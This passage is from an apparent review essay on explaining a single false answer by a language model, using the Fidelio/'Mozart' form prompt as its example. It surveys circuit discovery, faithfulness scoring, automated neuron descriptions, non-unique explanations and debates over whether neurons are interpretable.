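The training data are the same for both Fidelio prompts, so the data alone cannot explain why only the form failed, and neither can the general explanation. An investigator has to combine a fact about the training data with a difference between the prompts.

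In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show how the two can work together. They first trained two copies of a small model, Pythia 410M, on the capitals of a set of countries. One copy saw these capitals only in statements such as "The capital of X is Y," while the other also saw them in four more formats, including questions and labels. They then trained both copies identically on the capitals of different, invented countries, using only statements. The table shows how often each copy produced the new capitals.

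| Earlier training | "The capital of X is" | "- Capital of X:" |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Five formats | 99.7% | 97.7% |

The difference in training explains why one copy fails on the second prompt and the other succeeds. But the statements-only copy has the same training whichever prompt it gets, so training alone cannot explain why it succeeds on the first and fails on the second, and the difference comes from the wording. In a related experiment, ending the second prompt with "is" instead of a colon raised accuracy from 0.2% to 81.4%. Replacing the failing prompt's activations just before the answer with those from the successful prompt also restored most of the answers.

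The training examples that made the second prompt work did not mention the new countries. Even examples with wrong capitals raised accuracy on that prompt from 0% to 64%. If the same holds for Fidelio, the relevant documents might be forms about other subjects, and a search for documents about the opera would miss them. These results come from small models and mostly invented facts.

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) puts pieces of a prompt into many new sentences to find which pieces repeatedly trigger the same false answer, then checks how those pieces and the answer are associated in the training text. For the form, this might show that "Composer:" tends to trigger "Mozart" and that the two often appear together in the training text. The plain question does not contain "Composer:", so this would help explain the contrast between the two prompts.

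An investigator could also use influence functions to compare the prompts, by calculating each document's influence on "Mozart" after the form and subtracting its influence on "Mozart" after the question. A document's two scores can differ because each prompt produces a different gradient. The documents with the largest differences might explain why the format matters. But the scores often missed the expected sentences in the tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, so the investigator would still need to retrain the model without those documents and run both prompts again.

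## What a full explanation of one false answer would require

An investigator might explain the Fidelio error by proposing that the label "Composer:" activates a group of neurons that favour "Mozart", a common name in text about opera, and that their effect outweighs the model's support for "Beethoven". This explanation is plausible but may be wrong.

Ameisen and colleagues judge attribution graphs by whether people can understand them, whether they are enough to account for the output, and whether the model really uses the mechanisms they describe. An explanation of one false answer has to do more. The proposal about "Composer:" would have to meet five requirements:

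1. It must be faithful, meaning that it describes steps the model actually takes. The investigator can switch the neurons off while the model processes the form. If Mozart's lead over Beethoven stays the same, and no backup has taken over, the proposal is false.
2. It must fit the contrast. If the neurons are just as active after the plain question, they may contribute to "Mozart", but they don't explain why only the form failed.
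3. It must be brief enough for a person to follow. A record of every activation in both runs would contain the difference between them, but nobody could read it.
4. It must correctly predict the answers to new variants of the prompt. Replacing "Composer:" with "Written by:" should bring back "Beethoven", and "Composer:" should cause errors about some other operas. The investigator should write these predictions down first, and repeat each prompt to allow for random variation.
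5. It must lead to a repair that works without knowing the answer beforehand. Weakening the neurons should correct this form and others like it, without spoiling answers that were already right.

The best cases so far each miss at least one of these requirements. The account of the false answer about Andrej Karpathy explains why the model didn't decline to answer, but not why it failed to give a correct title. Copying an internal state from a prompt wording that works into one that fails corrects many errors, but it requires already having a wording that works.

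The requirements can also conflict, since making a graph easier to read can make it less complete. Ameisen and colleagues measured completeness as roughly the share of the input to a graph's important nodes that comes from identified features. For one prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.58.

### Circuits for one prompt

Wu and Barez search the original model for the mechanism behind one answer, without building a replacement model. They treat the model as a network of attention heads and MLP layers, with a connection wherever the output of one part feeds into a later one. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct has 386,713 such connections. A query circuit is a small subset of them that responds to one prompt much as the whole model does.

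The standard method for finding the important connections needs a second prompt that lacks the key information. It estimates how the model's preference for the right answer would change if each connection carried its signal from the second prompt, and keeps the connections with the largest effects. Testing every connection directly took about five hours for one prompt in GPT-2 Large, while estimating the effects of all of them at once took less than ten seconds.

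The circuit found depends on the second prompt used for comparison. For multiple-choice questions, Wu and Barez kept the options but replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?", so their circuits show how the model connects a question with its options. An earlier benchmark instead changed the option labels from letters to numbers, which mostly identifies connections that match labels.

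Removing the opera's name from the Fidelio form would similarly show which connections use it. To find out why the form and the question get different answers, an investigator would have to use the question as the second prompt and find a way to line up the tokens of the two prompts. Wu and Barez did not try this kind of comparison.

### Scoring a circuit

Wu and Barez score a query circuit by how far its result differs from the model's. They call the score normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF):

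$$\mathrm{NDF}=1-\min\left(\left|\frac{L_{\text{model}}-L_{\text{circuit}}}{L_{\text{model}}-L_{\text{second}}}\right|,\,1\right).$$

Here $L$ measures the preference for the right answer. In the example below, it is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. $L_{\text{model}}$ and $L_{\text{circuit}}$ are the values of $L$ for the whole model and the circuit on the prompt, and $L_{\text{second}}$ is the value for the whole model on the second prompt. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the model exactly.

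For one question about marketing, the model scored −0.04 on the original prompt and −0.16 on the second, a difference of 0.12. A circuit of 5,000 connections scored 0.10, which differs from the model's score on the original prompt by 0.14. The ratio of 0.14 to 0.12 is 1.17, which the formula caps at 1, so the NDF is 0.

An older score divides the circuit's gain over the second prompt by the model's gain. The result is 0.26/0.12, or about 2.2, which implies that the circuit recovered more than twice the model's performance. But the circuit leaned towards the right option, while the model leaned slightly away from it. The NDF correctly rejects the circuit, which would explain the error poorly because it doesn't reproduce it.

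However, a circuit can have a high NDF and still give a different answer from the model. Suppose $L$, Beethoven's margin over Mozart, is −0.5 after the form, −3.0 after a form with no opera's name, and +0.1 in a proposed circuit. The NDF is 1 − 0.6/2.5, or 0.76, yet the circuit answers "Beethoven" and the model answers "Mozart". Anyone explaining a false answer should therefore also check that the circuit gives it.

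### When a paraphrase finds the circuit

The standard search can miss a compact explanation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, it needed about 200,000 connections, or 51.7% of those in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, to reach an average NDF of 0.6. Wu and Barez reached the same score with 5,000 connections, or 1.3%, by also searching on paraphrases. For each question, they had GPT-4o write nine rewordings, ran the standard search on all ten versions, tested the resulting circuits on the original question and kept the best one.

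A search for the circuit behind a model's answer can fail on the original wording but succeed on a paraphrase. When GPT-2 Small had to name who receives something, the search on one sentence found no small, faithful circuit for that sentence, but searches on other sentences found one. These "paraphrases" had the same pattern but could involve different people, so the best explanation of one sentence came from analysing another.

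Wu and Barez blame the search method, which scores each connection separately and so misses how connections work together. The method is also noisy, and slightly different scores can change which connections it selects. They compare each version of the prompt to a lottery ticket, but luck alone doesn't explain the result. On astronomy questions, the best of ten randomly chosen circuits stayed at an NDF of about 0.2 until it had more than 50,000 connections.

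A failed search is therefore weak evidence that an answer has no compact mechanism, and a search that succeeds may have found only one of several circuits. For one sentence, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 connections each: one for the general skill, one from the original sentence and five from paraphrases. All seven shared 66 connections, and the circuit from the original sentence lacked 23 that the other six had. Connections that recur across circuits deserve more trust than those found in only one.

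Searching on paraphrases is especially risky when one wording succeeds and a near-identical one fails. The method assumes that the model processes the rewordings in much the same way, and the different answers put that in doubt. A circuit found with the plain Fidelio question might describe how the model gets "Beethoven" rather than "Mozart", even if it scores well on the form. An investigator could reduce this risk by using only rewordings that also produce "Mozart".

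Wu and Barez also tested whether more faithful circuits lead to better repairs. They used 32 prompts, such as "The doctor said that", after which GPT-2 Small gave "he" and "she" very different probabilities. The average gap was 0.54. They then switched off gender-related features in the best and worst of ten circuits. This reduced the gap by 0.063 with the best circuits, only about 12%, and by 0.011 with the worst. The repair doesn't require knowing the right answer, but the researchers had to suspect that gender was the cause.

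The circuits become less faithful in larger models. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, a circuit with 5,000 connections reached an NDF of about 0.4. Each circuit also explains only one token, so it can't show how the model produced a longer answer, such as Karpathy's supposed paper title. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace influence from the prompt through each piece of text the model has already written. Their method covers longer answers, but they do not present it as a direct account of the model's internal computation.

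### Putting a circuit into words

A circuit of 5,000 connections may be compact for a computer, but it is far too long for a person to read. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the step from a circuit to a description. Their system works as follows:

1. It identifies the neurons that contributed most to the model's top output logits.
2. For each neuron, it records which tokens in the prompt activated it and which outputs it made more or less likely.
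3. It groups neurons with similar records.
4. One language model proposes descriptions of each group, and another tries to predict the group's record from each description alone. The system keeps the description that gives the best predictions.

They compared these descriptions with a human expert's, using eight groups of neurons from the circuit that links Dallas to Austin. Predictions of what activated a group had an average correlation with the true record of 0.77 when based on the automatic descriptions and 0.78 when based on the expert's. For predictions of a group's effects on the output, the figures were 0.81 and 0.65. The automatic scores come from the best of 20 attempts, which gives the system an advantage.

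The groups also affected the answer. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off most other groups changed little.

Another test with the same model comes closer to the single-case question, although it concerns harmful advice rather than false facts. A hurried user mentions five leftover pills, and the model sometimes recommends taking them all at once. Earlier researchers had written 150 variants of this prompt with similar meanings, and the share of harmful replies ranged from 0% to 88.5% depending on the variant. ADAG identified 13 neurons, active on the word "pills", that tended to contribute more in the safer variants (a correlation of −0.70 with the harmful share). Another 23 neurons, active on the word "ridiculous", tended to contribute more in the harmful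 variants (+0.71).

Switching off the first group in the original prompt raised harmful replies from 28% to 88%, though about a fifth of the replies became incoherent. Switching off the second group lowered harmful replies to 12%. These results link particular words to the neurons they activate and to the outcome. They don't yet meet the requirement of predicting new variants, because the correlations come from the same prompts that the system used to form the groups.

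Switching off a third group, of 51 neurons, eliminated harmful replies, but Arora, Wu and colleagues think this group helps the model follow instructions in general. An engineer who tested the repair only on this prompt could damage many other answers without noticing.

### What a replacement model leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues use the term "dark matter" for the part of a model's computation that their features don't capture. In the graphs for their 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt entirely through features. The rest came from error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

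A replacement model can also shorten an explanation by leaving out real steps. When the 18-layer model completed an analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen, one kind of replacement showed a seven-step chain through Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. This is easier to read, but it could hide a process in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other.

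There is evidence that better tools can close some of this gap. With the same number of features, replacing the separate transcoders for each layer with a cross-layer transcoder raised the share of influence traced from 37% to 61%. Query circuits don't use learned features at all, and Arora and colleagues also avoid them by building circuits from the model's own neurons.

These alternatives also have gaps. ADAG's tracing simplifies how the model's parts respond to changes, and doesn't trace how attention layers select which tokens to use. Query circuits can include that step, but they treat a whole MLP layer as one part, which is too coarse to identify a concept. These gaps don't show that a full account is impossible, because the researcher can inspect every parameter and repeat every computation. It is harder to establish whether only one account is correct, and whether it can be short.

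### Several explanations that fit equally well

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. An explanation of a neural network may not be identifiable. Suppose a small network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It might check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it might check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either is true. Both procedures give the same output for every input.

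*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found more than one valid explanation at every stage of explaining small networks. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also passed a test that intervenes on the network's activations, so such tests don't always narrow the explanations to one.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a language model as strongly non-unique on a task if two circuits are both faithful to within a chosen tolerance but share few connections. In the Fidelio example, one faithful circuit might run through neurons for opera and another through neurons for the layout of forms.

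*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested for alternative circuits in pretrained models from three families. It took the group of neurons that a typical study would report for a question and tried every subset of it. Alternative circuits were more common when the model was unsure of its answer than when it was confident, so close errors, such as the one on the Fidelio form, may be harder to explain than confident ones. Setting neurons to zero also gave completely different results from replacing their activations with sampled ones, even for the same neurons.

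An investigator makes many such choices, including how to disable a component, what to measure and how to word the prompt. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied choices like these and found that the resulting circuits differed less than random circuits of the same size did, with instability scores of 0.27 and 0.42. The circuits therefore carry some information, but their agreement in function was barely better than chance, at 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For this reason, the paper rejects the idea that its circuits are different versions of one mechanism.

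The title of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) expresses the opposite view. The paper describes evidence that different templates for one task lead to systematically different circuits, which fall into "prompt families". This might help with near-identical pairs, because if the question and the form belong to different families, the difference between their circuits may be what the investigator is looking for, not noise. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) asks whether researchers should think of a circuit as a "fuzzy" structure that varies with the input.

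Other researchers try to make the results more stable. *CIRCUS* (2026) runs the analysis under many settings and counts how often each connection appears, which separates a stable core from the parts that depend on the settings. The method has worked on short factual prompts, but only in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and its counts depend on which settings the researcher includes. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the examples used to find it. An investigator could apply this method to one false answer by collecting rewordings of the prompt that all produce the same error.

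A stable explanation can still be unfaithful, because a method can make the same mistake every time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recalls a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run many tests without correcting for chance. The paper reports that common interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. It recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain the explanation is.

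Having more than one explanation is a bigger problem in some cases than in others. Two circuits may each be sufficient because the model contains a mechanism and a backup, like Suzy's and Billy's rocks. A full explanation should then include both and identify which one produced the answer. If two explanations make different predictions about new prompts, the investigator can test them by running those prompts. But if they make the same predictions for every prompt and every intervention anyone can perform, no experiment can distinguish them. This would be a limit in principle, but it wouldn't matter to someone who only wants to repair the model.

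### Many small influences

An answer may also have one complete explanation that is too long to be useful. In the invented figures, Beethoven's margin over Mozart is 1.5 logits lower after the form than after the question. Three neurons could each account for 0.5 of this difference, or 1,500 neurons could each account for 0.001. In the second case, removing any one neuron would have no visible effect, so none would count as a cause under a but-for test.

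An effect with many causes can still have a short explanation. Huge numbers of gas molecules push on a piston, but an engineer needs only the pressure. Similarly, "the form activates more associations with Mozart" may be a good explanation if all 1,500 neurons relate to Mozart, but no short sentence will describe them faithfully if they relate to unconnected topics and their effects just happen to add up.

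Some recent work supports the optimistic view. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata cautions that these shares depend on how weak activations are counted and what counts as a single job. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

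*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested this view in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some groups of its MLP neurons, called experts, for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's loss, or average prediction error, by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

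*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to stay within the same 2.9% limit. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed, and with it the number of possible causes, rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

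Neither result shows how many neurons matter to one false answer. Most of the 286,000 may serve functions common to both Fidelio prompts, such as keeping the output in English, and so play no part in the contrast between them. But some answers may change even when average loss rises only slightly. Weak activations could determine whether the model answers "Mozart" or "Beethoven" when the two are almost equally likely, and descriptions capture weak activations least precisely.

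Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons in the models they studied, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its effect can be described in a few words even though the two facts are unrelated. But the experiments induced errors on facts the models otherwise got right, and a natural error may not have such a clear theme.

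An investigator could test this on two nearly identical prompts, one answered correctly and one not, by ranking neurons by how much each contributes to the difference in margin. The investigator could then copy activations from the successful run into the failing one, starting with the largest contributors, and count how many it takes to correct the answer. If 20 are enough, a short explanation is possible. If it takes thousands, the investigator could ask a second model to describe them as a group, then use the description to predict which new forms of the prompt will fail. If such descriptions kept failing across many errors, even with accurate measurements of every neuron, that would be evidence for a limit of principle.

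### Whether a full explanation is worth having

Some researchers doubt that anyone needs such complete explanations. A company that wants fewer false statements can give its model web search, train it to abstain or add a detector, without knowing what caused any particular error. Explaining errors one by one might bring no general improvement.

Readable parts are not necessarily better tools either. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons had the practical advantage of requiring no extra training, but these results do not show that understanding a model gives more control over it.

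*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* is more critical of repairs based on circuits. When circuits consisted of large components, removing the circuit for one task harmed performance on other tasks as much as on that task. Circuits of neurons were more specific to their task, but they shared few neurons across examples of it. The paper concludes that circuits are not a precise way to control a model, though they may still be useful to researchers who are careful about their claims.

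A further objection is that even a perfect account of why one form produced "Mozart" has little value unless it helps to predict other failures. This objection rests on the original reasons for studying models' internal workings, which include anticipating harmful behaviour before it appears in use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) returns to those reasons.

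The strongest reply is that a repair can appear to work while leaving the fault in place. Shone and Dunlap tested "unlearning" methods, which developers use to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and studying neurons helped show how. Similarly, a developer could train a model to answer "Beethoven" to the Fidelio form and never discover that the same format still causes errors about other operas.

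How much explanation is enough depends on who needs it. An engineer whose website sends every query to the model as a form can replace the template with a question, check that the answers improve and stop there. The model's developer has more reason to find the mechanism, because other customers may be using formats that nobody has tested.
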